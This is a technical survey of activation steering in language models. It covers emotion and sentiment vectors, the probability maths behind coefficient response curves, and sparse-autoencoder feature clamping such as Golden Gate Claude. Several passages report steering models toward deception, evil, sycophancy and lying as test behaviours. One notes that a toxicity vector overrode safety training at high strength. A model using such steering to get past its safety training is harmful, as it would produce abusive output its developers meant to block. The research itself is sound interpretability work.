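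Three coefficient settings and a baseline are enough to test whether readers' ratings generally rise with the coefficient. The ratings rose at every step in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and emotion, whereas a random order would have a one in 24 chance of doing so. In one of the three exceptions, the rating fell by a negligible 0.02 points. The largest fall was for disgust in Llama, where the rating dropped by more than seven points between coefficients of 5 and 10.

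The ratings cover no coefficients between 10 and 50, so they can't show whether the score rises smoothly. In Llama, the average score rose by about 0.8 points per unit of the coefficient between 5 and 10, but by only 0.08 per unit between 10 and 50. The score could have levelled off at 15, climbed slowly to 50, or peaked at 30 and started to fall.

The scores also cover only the top of the scale. Even without steering, the averages were about 70, in the band that the judge's instructions call "strong and vivid expression". The experiment therefore tested whether steering could make emotional answers more emotional, and provides little evidence about faint emotions. In a check with ten answers per emotion, the judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with those of two human raters, but only 0.57 for sadness.

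In Qwen2.5-7B, the answers also moved further in meaning from the unsteered ones. GPT-4o rated their similarity at 90.6 out of 100 with a coefficient of 5, 86.9 with 10 and 76.8 with 50. Some of the drop from 100 to 90.6 may be due to chance, because the model sampled its words at random and even two unsteered answers would have differed.

Emotion scores can change abruptly over a small increase in the coefficient. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, steered from aggressive towards calm. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, a classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. Testing only at 0.01 and 0.05 would not have shown how narrow the transition was.

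*PERSONA* (2026) tested both ends of the Big Five traits at coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Three judge models from different organisations all found that the trait became stronger as the coefficient rose, up to a ceiling, so one judge's bias is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, four settings are too few to show much about the spacing between levels. Some models may barely respond to the size of the coefficient. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), stronger emotional steering changed the decisions of many small models more, but in the Gemma 3 models the effect was almost the same at every strength.

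### Sentiment in news summaries

A summary is a stricter test of steering than an open-ended story because it has to stay faithful to its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the sentiment, reading difficulty, topic and toxicity of summaries written by 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors and tried eleven values of the coefficient λ from −5 to 5. Automatic measures scored sentiment from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

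In Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment rose at every step. The averages for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, show how even the steps were over part of the range:

| λ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Each of the first three steps raised the average score by between 0.22 and 0.28, and the last raised it by 0.59. Scores for individual summaries varied widely. At λ = 1 they had a spread of 0.5, so many summaries must still have been neutral or negative.

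Reading difficulty changed most at small coefficients. GPT-5 mini rated the simplicity of the summaries from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.17 at λ = −1 to 0.80 without steering and 0.94 at λ = 0.5. It hardly changed between 0.5 and 1.5. Fluency stayed above 0.9 from −1 to 1 but fell to 0.69 at 1.5 and 0.45 at 2. Unlike with disgust, most of the change therefore happened at coefficients where fluency was still high.

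Toxicity barely changed until λ reached about 2, where the text often broke down into repeated insults. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector could overcome only at strengths that also damaged the writing.

For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the summaries' similarity to human-written references was stable for λ between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. But this measure missed some factual errors. The researchers checked 25 summaries by hand at each of three settings and counted contradictions of the source article. The 1-billion-parameter model produced 4 without steering, 10 at λ = −1.5 and 9 at λ = 1.5. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 1, 3 and 4, respectively.

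One article reported that the airline Finnair faced criticism after wrongly denying that it flew over Ukraine. When steered toward positive sentiment with a coefficient of 1.5, the small model wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The summary was fluent and positive, as requested, but it reversed the story. Steering for readability caused fewer new errors, probably because simpler words need not change the facts.

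### A phrase in the prompt could match a moderate coefficient

Neither Diallo and colleagues nor Yong and colleagues compared their coefficients with prompts that set the strength of an emotion, although both papers argue that prompting offers less precise control. Braun and colleagues did compare steering with prompting. To prompt for positive sentiment, they added "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints" to the request for a summary, and they used a similar phrase for negative sentiment.

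In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the positive phrase produced an average sentiment of 0.27, slightly more than steering at λ = 1. The negative phrase produced −0.30, the same as steering at −1. Steering at ±2 could shift sentiment further but was more likely to damage the text, whereas prompting had almost no effect on quality. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong.

Combining a phrase with steering had the strongest effect. In Gemma 3 12B, a phrase with a coefficient of ±0.5 moved sentiment to about ±0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about ±1.5 for a similar change. At the same coefficient, the combination could damage the text more than steering alone, but it needed a smaller coefficient to reach the same tone. The researchers conclude that the combination offers the best balance between control and quality.

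It may not be the best way to vary sentiment gradually, however. The researchers used the negative phrase for every coefficient below zero, no phrase at zero and the positive phrase above it, so the prompt changed abruptly in the middle of the scale. Sentiment moved sharply between −0.5 and 0.5, and stronger steering added little beyond that range. A developer could avoid the abrupt change by keeping one phrase and varying only the coefficient, or by adding words such as "slightly" to the phrase, but the experiment tested neither option.

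## Why the response to a coefficient bends: eleven models and fifty behaviours

In many of the experiments so far, a trait's intensity rose unevenly with the steering coefficient and then levelled off, and the text became incoherent at the strongest settings. Much of this follows from how a language model turns activations into words. Each equal increase in the coefficient multiplies the probabilities of words associated with the trait, but the probabilities of all words must add up to 1, so the growth has to slow down.

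Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the consequences in a simplified model and found most of them in eleven real language models, where the chance of a trait appearing usually followed an S-curve as the coefficient increased. In a test of fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the trait instead grew stronger and then weaker again. These results can both be right because the researchers measured different things over different ranges. Neither curve describes every prompt, since the same coefficient can push some answers towards a trait and others away from it.

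### From adding a vector to multiplying probabilities

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then converts the scores to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(z) = exp(score of z) / Σ exp(score of z′)

Here z is one token and the sum runs over all tokens z′. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its share by 2.718, and the division then makes all the shares add up to 1 again.

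The simplified model computes each token's score directly from the steered activation, as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Adding αv to the activation therefore adds α times a fixed amount, M(z), to each token's score. Since v is a difference of means, M(z) is the token's average score after texts with the trait minus its average score after texts without it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The score of a token is then the natural logarithm of its true probability, plus a constant that cancels in the division. This gives M a plain meaning:

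M(z) = average log p(z) after texts with the trait − average log p(z) after texts without it

A token with M = 1 is typically 2.7 times as likely after texts with the trait, and a token with M = 2 is 7.4 times as likely. M is 0 for a token that is equally common in both and negative for one that the trait makes rarer. With steering, the score of z becomes log p(z) + αM(z), and the conversion to probabilities gives

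p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

So steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and then rescales everything to add up to 1.

### An example with three words

Suppose only three words can come next. "The" has a probability of 0.949 and M = 0, "glad" has 0.05 and M = 1, and "ecstatic" has 0.001 and M = 2. The table shows their probabilities in per cent as a developer steers towards joy.

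| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 94.9 | 86.9 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| "glad" | 5.0 | 12.4 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 | 24.4 | 11.0 |
| "ecstatic" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 17.1 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| Both joy words | 5.1 | 13.1 | 30.9 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 96.9 | 99.5 |

The first step in the coefficient adds 8 percentage points to the frequency of joy words, the third adds 29 and the last adds less than 3. To get joy words a quarter, half and three quarters of the time, a developer would need coefficients of about 1.7, 2.7 and 3.5.

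The choice of joy words also changes. "Ecstatic" makes up 2% of them without steering, 52% at α = 4 and 89% at α = 6. With a judge that only answers yes or no, the curve would therefore nearly level off after α = 4, even though the wording keeps getting stronger.

### Single words peak, but the trait keeps rising

"Glad" is a joyful word, yet strong steering towards joy makes it rarer. The reason lies in the rate at which a token's probability changes:

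dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

The average covers all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once its M is below. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises steadily and passes the M of one token after another. "Glad" peaks at 45% when the average reaches 1, at α ≈ 3.4, which lies between two columns of the table.

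Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token behaves this way, with a single peak. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which always gain probability, and those with the lowest, which always lose it. They also prove that words unrelated to the trait peak at lower coefficients than words that belong to it. They call the range between those peaks a sweet spot, where unrelated words are already becoming less likely and the model still has a varied choice of words for the trait.

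The coefficient at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt. If "ecstatic" started at 1% instead of 0.1%, and "the" started 0.9 percentage points lower, the probability of "glad" would peak at α ≈ 2.3. A coefficient that produces mild joy after one prompt can therefore produce extreme joy after another.

Their second result concerns all the words of a trait together. Let F(α) be their combined probability. Then

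F(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + ν(α))))

where r is the log-odds of the trait without steering, log(F(0) / (1 − F(0))), and ν(α) adds up, from 0 to α, the gap between the average M of the trait's words and the average M of all others. With a constant gap, this would be the standard S-curve known as the logistic function. In practice the gap varies, which stretches or compresses parts of the S. For the target trait it is always positive, so F never falls.

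*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had earlier derived a lower limit on the behaviour, a curve with the same S shape minus an error term that grows exponentially with the coefficient. Because of that term, the guarantee covers only moderate steering.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived an S-curve in a different way. They assume that a model has a degree of belief that it should answer as a given persona, and that steering and examples in the prompt each add to the log-odds of that belief. To test this, they asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, varying the coefficient and putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt.

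The formula predicted the model's probabilities at coefficients left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. Adding examples to the prompt also produced an S-curve, so the bend is not unique to steering. The prompts varied only in the number of examples, so degree words such as "slightly" might behave differently.

### The cost of a small push

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. For small coefficients, the third result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues is

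increase in loss ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α itself because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss, and a curve is flat at its lowest point.

Halving a small coefficient therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter but the change in the trait only to about half, so weak steering is a good trade-off as long as the trait shows at all. In the three-word example, Var(M) is 0.051, so the formula for small coefficients gives a rise in loss of about 0.026α². The exact increase is 0.036 at α = 1, 0.21 at α = 2 and 0.70 at α = 3, where the formula gives only 0.23. An increase of 0.70 means that the actual next word typically gets half its former probability.

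The claim that steering always does harm depends on the model being perfectly trained. If joyful words were less common in a model's output than in its training data, steering it slightly towards joy could lower the loss.

### Why an extreme coefficient erases the prompt

In a real transformer, further layers follow the steered one. Before each of them uses the residual stream, it normalises it, which means rescaling the vector to a standard length. In the common version called RMSNorm, this is

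normalise(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

followed by fixed weights for each of the d numbers in h. Because the later layers always work from vectors of standard length, their outputs stay below a fixed size however hard the developer pushes.

Let R(α) be the sum of those outputs. At the top of the stack, the model normalises h + αv + R(α) and computes the scores from the result. As α grows, only αv keeps getting longer, so

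normalise(h + αv + R(α)) → normalise(v)

If the push is 100 times as long as everything else combined, the normalised vector differs from the direction of v by at most about 1%. The prompt affects the scores only through h and R(α), so it has almost no influence. A question about taxes and a request for a poem then lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next word. If the developer also steers every generated token, these probabilities barely change from one word to the next, which helps explain why strongly steered text is so repetitive.

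Normalisation also changes the ends of the curves. In the simplified model, the probability of the joy words approaches 100% and the loss grows without limit. In a transformer, both level off, with the probability of the trait settling at the trait's share of the fixed list.

### What happened in eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these results on a one-layer model with 9 million parameters and on ten models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards twelve concepts, including traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as mathematics and medicine.

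To look for the peaks, the researchers tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose to a peak and then fell as the coefficient increased, while a few rose throughout. Many of the tokens were clearly related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "superior" and "brilliant" for sycophancy. The same pattern appeared with vectors built from only ten texts of each kind instead of 500, and when the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt.

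In the simplified model, the tokens with the highest M dominate at high coefficients. In the actual language models, this held when the researchers steered the last layer but generally not when they steered the middle layers, where later layers still transform the effect of steering.

Much as expected, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large coefficients in every model. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

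The evidence for the S-curve is weaker. The paper calls the trend mostly sigmoidal in its main text and says in the appendix that the prediction was "more often true than false". Steering early layers gave erratic curves. Results were also less regular in Llama 2, and less regular for lying than for joy. In some cases, the most likely token over a range of coefficients was a hyphen or a full stop, so the trait faded from the text before it came back.

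At least one irregular curve resulted largely from how the judge model rated the text. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the trait seemed to increase, dip and increase again. The early increase came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had rated as evil. After the researchers gave the judge examples of sadness and gloom that should not count as evil, most of the early spike disappeared. Three judges trained to follow instructions generally produced similar S-curves, while a small model without that training gave unreliable ratings.

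### Assumptions that real models break

The theory treats a trait as a set of words. It assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that every context contains tokens from a single concept, and that a token's probability depends on the context only through that concept. Joy fits these assumptions fairly well because it has its own vocabulary. Formality fits less well because it also depends on sentence structure and on words that appear in all kinds of text. Lying fits worst because whether a sentence is a lie depends on the facts, which may be why its curves were less regular.

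The formulas also cover one token at a time. In a longer text, each word becomes part of the context for the next, so a single "ecstatic" can make further joyful words more likely even without steering.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest coefficient that doesn't make the text degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest expression of the trait at an acceptable loss. This narrows the search, but they don't offer a formula for the best coefficient, so a developer still has to generate text and measure it.

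### Fifty behaviours that rise and fall

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a much wider range of behaviours on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their fifty targets include personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, character types such as pirates, styles such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each target, they built a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

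Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily across the whole range and were close to zero at the largest coefficients. For most behaviours, the trait score trended downward across the coefficients tested, so most of those coefficients must have been too strong. A few behaviours, mainly matters of style, did better with stronger steering.

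Only coefficients below the peak are useful for graded control, because raising the coefficient past the peak weakens the trait and makes the text worse. Since the coefficients were in whole steps and the peak came early, many behaviours may have had only a few usable settings. The usable range can be just as narrow when a developer clamps a single feature.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the model who to be. These are the average trait scores for four of the five types of behaviour:

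| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This resembles the earlier finding that steering works best for broad targets.

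The ranking of the behaviour types is less certain than the inverted U, because it changed between tests. In the test of different coefficients, character types and style reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In the comparison with prompts, personality traits scored highest. Public figures came last in both. Bas and Novak do not explain why the position of personality traits changed.

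Steered answers also averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted ones. The steered averages cover all trials, so they may include coefficients that no developer would choose.

In another test, on a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector. But the difference between the two groups of activations also shrank as they added examples. If they did not rescale the vectors, a coefficient of 5 gave a smaller push when there were more examples, and part of the apparent gain could come from this change in scale.

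The response can also take shapes other than an inverted U. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three shapes for five traits in one larger model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate coefficients made performance worse and high ones produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and caution about risk, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour.

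The paper argues that both the direction and the size of a push affect coherence. It cites the autonomy vector, which was still usable at a coefficient of 3 when the deference vector was not. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so size could equally well explain the difference.

### How an S-curve becomes an inverted U

The two judges scored different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A page of "joyful joyful laughter" would count, so the measured probability could stay high after the text had become incoherent. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each response showed the trait, using a separate rubric for each trait. Under that method, an incoherent answer would probably score low on a trait such as extraversion.

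The three-word example shows how one shape can turn into the other. The first row of this table repeats the combined probability of the joy words. The second gives an invented percentage of texts that remain readable, and the third is the product of the two.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | 5 | 13 | 31 | 60 | 86 | 97 | 99 |
| Readable | 100 | 98 | 90 | 75 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
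| Joyful and readable | 5 | 13 | 28 | 45 | 39 | 15 | 5 |

The share of joyful texts never falls, but the share that is both joyful and readable peaks at α = 3.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the two parts separately in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question they prepared one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. They treated each answer's probability as a product:

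P(answer) = P(usable answer) × P(this side of the trait)

The ratio of the two answers' probabilities then gives the model's preference for the trait, because the first factor cancels. Their sum gives the output's usefulness, which the paper calls utility.

The log-odds of the preference rose in a straight line at small coefficients, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions before levelling off. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the model's weights by a variable amount instead of adding a vector. Because they scored prepared answers, the results don't directly show how text the model writes freely would read.

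Xu and colleagues explain both curves by how far steering moves the activation from the region of activation space that a model normally uses. A small push keeps the activation in or near this region, while a large one produces activations that the later layers never received during training. Normalisation could also explain the flattening, since all scores approach fixed values at large coefficients. Both effects could operate at once.

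The shape of the response also depends on the range of coefficients tested. Blas and colleagues found nearly straight responses for personality, but they stopped at the strongest useful setting, before the collapse. Bas and Novak went far beyond the peak, so their curves mostly fall. Readers' ratings of joy climbed and then dropped at the last setting, because the range ended just after the peak. Papers that report a line, an S or an inverted U may therefore have measured different parts of similar curves.

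### The same coefficient on different prompts

An S-curve implies that prompts will respond unequally even if steering shifts the log-odds of a trait equally for all of them. Suppose a coefficient adds 2 to the log-odds. A prompt that starts with a 1% chance of the trait moves to 7%, one that starts at 50% moves to 88%, and one that starts at 95% moves to 99%. A smooth average over many prompts can hide these differences, just as averaging eight emotions hid the jumps in individual emotions.

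Real models vary more than this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat using questions with two possible answers. One question asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. For each behaviour, Braun built a steering vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1, and measured how the difference between the two answers' scores changed on 500 other questions.

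Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50%, no better than chance, for others. If the effects followed a bell curve and a third of them were negative, their standard deviation would be more than twice the average effect.

Different starting points can't explain these reversals. In the simplified model, steering changes the difference between two tokens' scores by α times the difference in their M, so the change is the same for every prompt. In Llama 2, even its sign varied between prompts. Where the effect was reversed, a higher coefficient could push the answers further in the wrong direction.

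Braun traces much of the problem to the examples behind each vector. A steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired examples. Steering works better and reverses fewer answers when these differences point in similar directions. The more their directions vary, the more they cancel out, which makes the average shorter. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the least steerable, more than four times as long. The typical cosine between a single difference and the steering vector was therefore about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least.

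Better training prompts did not solve this. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, with and without instructions, worked examples and a given answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet none of the seven was clearly best. The behaviours that were easy to steer were mostly the same for all seven, but the individual questions that responded varied much more. So an answer that moves the wrong way with one vector may move the right way with another for the same behaviour.

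Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of example overlapped less along the steering direction. Bas and Novak found no link between the separation of their two groups and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.05), but they measured separation by the size of the average difference. Braun divided the distance between the group averages by the spread within each group, which matters because groups with distant averages can still overlap if they are spread out enough.

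Braun ranked the behaviours by the slope of a straight line through the average responses at coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that when the response is curved, such a slope depends on which coefficients a researcher includes. Its own measurements did not fit a proportional response. A behaviour can look hard to steer simply because it is already near its ceiling.

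The proportion of reversed answers doesn't depend on fitting a line, but it comes from a single model, released in 2023, choosing between two fixed answers. It could be higher or lower in free writing. Developers can measure both of Braun's warning signs (the agreement between the individual differences and the overlap between the groups) before steering, from the activations they already need to build the vector.

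## Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama: what happens when a feature is clamped

Most of the experiments so far used steering vectors made from examples that researchers had sorted into texts with and without a trait. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without sorted examples, and it also measures how active each one is at every token. A developer can therefore clamp a concept, which means holding it at a fixed level instead of adding to whatever is already there. In May 2024 Anthropic used clamping to make a public version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Researchers who tried the same with small open models found it hard to get a strong effect without damaging the text, and a short instruction in the prompt worked much better.

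### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns from the activations of a language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. An encoder turns each activation h into a long list of numbers, one for each feature:

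fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training, and fᵢ is the value of feature i at that token. It is never negative. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, rescaled to length 1. Training penalises both the distance between h and this reconstruction and the sum of the feature values. The penalty on the sum drives most values to zero, so each reconstruction uses only a few directions. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at each token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

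Researchers don't choose which concepts the network learns, so they have to work out afterwards what a feature responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the highest activation values came almost entirely from references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and lower values from similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in Japanese, Russian and Greek.

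### Adding to a feature and clamping it

A developer can use a feature's direction d like any other steering vector:

h ← h + αd

To clamp the feature at a value c, the developer replaces f with c in the decoder's sum, leaves all the other features alone and puts back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Every other term cancels, which leaves

h ← h + (c − f)d

Where the concept is absent, f is 0, so clamping it at 8 has the same effect as adding 8. The two methods differ only where the concept is already present. This example uses an Eiffel Tower feature whose highest observed value is 4.77. The middle row is invented.

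| Text at this token | f | Push when adding 8 | Total | Push when clamping at 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about taxes | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A sentence about Paris | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| The name "Eiffel Tower" | 4.77 | 8 | 12.77 | 3.23 | 8 |

Clamping can also weaken a concept. At c = 2, it would add 2 to the feature's activation in the question about taxes but subtract 2.77 at the tower's name. Clamping at 0 removes the feature wherever it would have appeared, whereas adding 0 leaves the model unchanged.

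Adding therefore shifts a feature's value by a set amount, whereas clamping fixes the value itself. Even clamping doesn't guarantee the same amount of a trait in every answer, because the later layers combine the feature's value with everything else in the activation. The same clamp can have a faint effect after one prompt and a drastic one after another.

### Why a constant feature looks like an obsession

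In ordinary use, a feature's value depends on the text. The Eiffel Tower feature is active on 0.007% of tokens, about one in 14,000. During training, the later layers received high values of this feature almost only when the text was about the tower, and words about the tower were then likely to follow.

A high clamp sets the feature to the same high value at every token, even in a question about taxes. The feature no longer depends on the text, so it can't help the later layers distinguish a question about Paris from one about anything else. Adding to the feature preserves some difference, as the totals of 8 and 12.77 in the table show, but even 8 is well above 4.77, the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training text. With both methods, the concept is strongly present even when it is irrelevant, and the answers keep returning to it.

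Each mention of the tower makes another more likely, which reinforces the effect of steering. If steering adds a fixed amount to the feature's activation, the total also rises at those mentions, because the feature would be active there even without steering. Clamping prevents this rise at the steered layer, but the earlier mentions remain in the text and still make new ones more likely.

A single coefficient or clamp applies constant pressure throughout a response, which suits some traits better than others. It suits formality fairly well, because every sentence of a formal email should be formal. It suits a topic badly, and probably also humour, which belongs in only some sentences. A user can prompt the model to joke where a joke fits, but can't set that condition with a single coefficient or clamp.

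### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value. The appendix of *Scaling Monosemanticity* explains that they applied the clamp to every input and at every token, so it affected how the model processed the question as well as how it wrote the answer. In the best-known example, the question was "what is your physical form?" Claude normally replies that it has none, but with the clamp it replied that it was "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*.

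A few days after the paper appeared, Anthropic put a steered version called Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model justified by the pelican's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

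Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the strength of the clamp in this demo. It may have been lower than in the paper, because the model gave a milder answer in one user's saved conversation, *golden gate claude, round 1*. Asked who it was, the model said it was Claude, had no physical form and was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. A single conversation is weak evidence, though, since the wording of the question or chance could also explain the answer.

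Other features needed different strengths. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Clamping a feature for errors in code at three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a program that worked. Clamping the same feature at minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the correct program would have produced. The autoencoder cannot produce negative feature values, so a negative clamp sets the feature to a value it never has in normal use.

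Templeton and colleagues usually tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. Values within the range that the feature reaches in ordinary text typically had little interesting effect. They suspect this is because several related features are normally active together, while the clamp raises only one. At 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

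These selected examples, each at a single setting, show that a clamp can transform a large model's answers while leaving them readable. For a graded control, a user would also need the emphasis on bridges to grow evenly as the clamp rises from two to four to six times the maximum, which these examples don't test.

### An Eiffel Tower version of an 8-billion-parameter model

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the demo on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He used existing autoencoders and picked the only feature at layer 15 that clearly responded to the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest observed value was 4.77, the number in the example above.

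The first attempts used addition, with coefficients set by hand. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered as if it were a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8, and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, apart from perhaps a slight French flavour, and clearly mentioned the tower at 11, so no single coefficient worked for both prompts.

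The answer to the identity question may change at a lower coefficient because the question invites a short description of one thing, which the tower can easily replace. A list of business ideas has a strong expected form, and most of its words have nothing to do with towers. Zhou and colleagues' formality settings also gave different strengths on different questions, but here the same coefficient can produce a working answer to one question and a broken answer to another.

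Louapre also noticed that ten times the feature's maximum would be a coefficient of about 48 in this model, where nearly everything above 20 was already gibberish. The difference from Claude 3 Sonnet may come partly from how large the maximum is relative to the length, or norm, of the activation. At layer 15 the activations had a norm of about 15, so the feature's maximum was roughly a third of the norm, and ten times the maximum would have been more than three times the norm. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet was only 5% of the norm there, ten times the maximum would have been half the norm. Templeton and colleagues state their strengths only as multiples of the maximum, so this can't be checked from their results. Claude 3 Sonnet may also stay coherent under stronger steering.

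### A narrow range around half the norm

Louapre then tested a range of coefficients on 50 prompts. The open model GPT-OSS scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three measures: whether it referred to the tower, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

At low coefficients the answers were ordinary and never mentioned the tower. Around half the activation norm, references to the tower appeared, but fluency and instruction following dropped rather abruptly. At higher coefficients the references disappeared, as in the inverted U that Bas and Novak found, and the output turned into strings such as "E E E E E". The best coefficient was somewhere between 7.5 and 9.5, which is roughly half the norm, or about twice the feature's maximum.

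Louapre tested the best setting on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The average scores were 1.03 for references to the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score, the harmonic mean of the three measures for each answer, averaged only 0.44, although the separate averages suggest a mediocre but usable answer.

The harmonic mean of the three averages is 1.00, but the average overall score is only 0.44, which shows how inconsistent the answers were. An answer with a zero on any measure scores zero overall, and any other answer scores at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers failed completely on at least one measure. Many of these were presumably either fluent but didn't mention the tower, or mentioned it repeatedly but were incoherent.

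For comparison, Louapre gave the unsteered model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The prompt required a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response, even where the reference seemed unrelated. The prompted model scored 1.67 overall and 1.55 for fluency. It did better than the clamped model even though the prompt required much the same fixation. The model could still write a normal answer around the reference.

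### What clamping and other changes added

Clamping the feature at the coefficient that had worked best for adding it made the model mention the tower more often without lowering the other scores. Louapre suggests this is because clamping stops the feature from climbing too high as the answer fills with mentions of the tower, and because it may counteract other features that suppress the concept.

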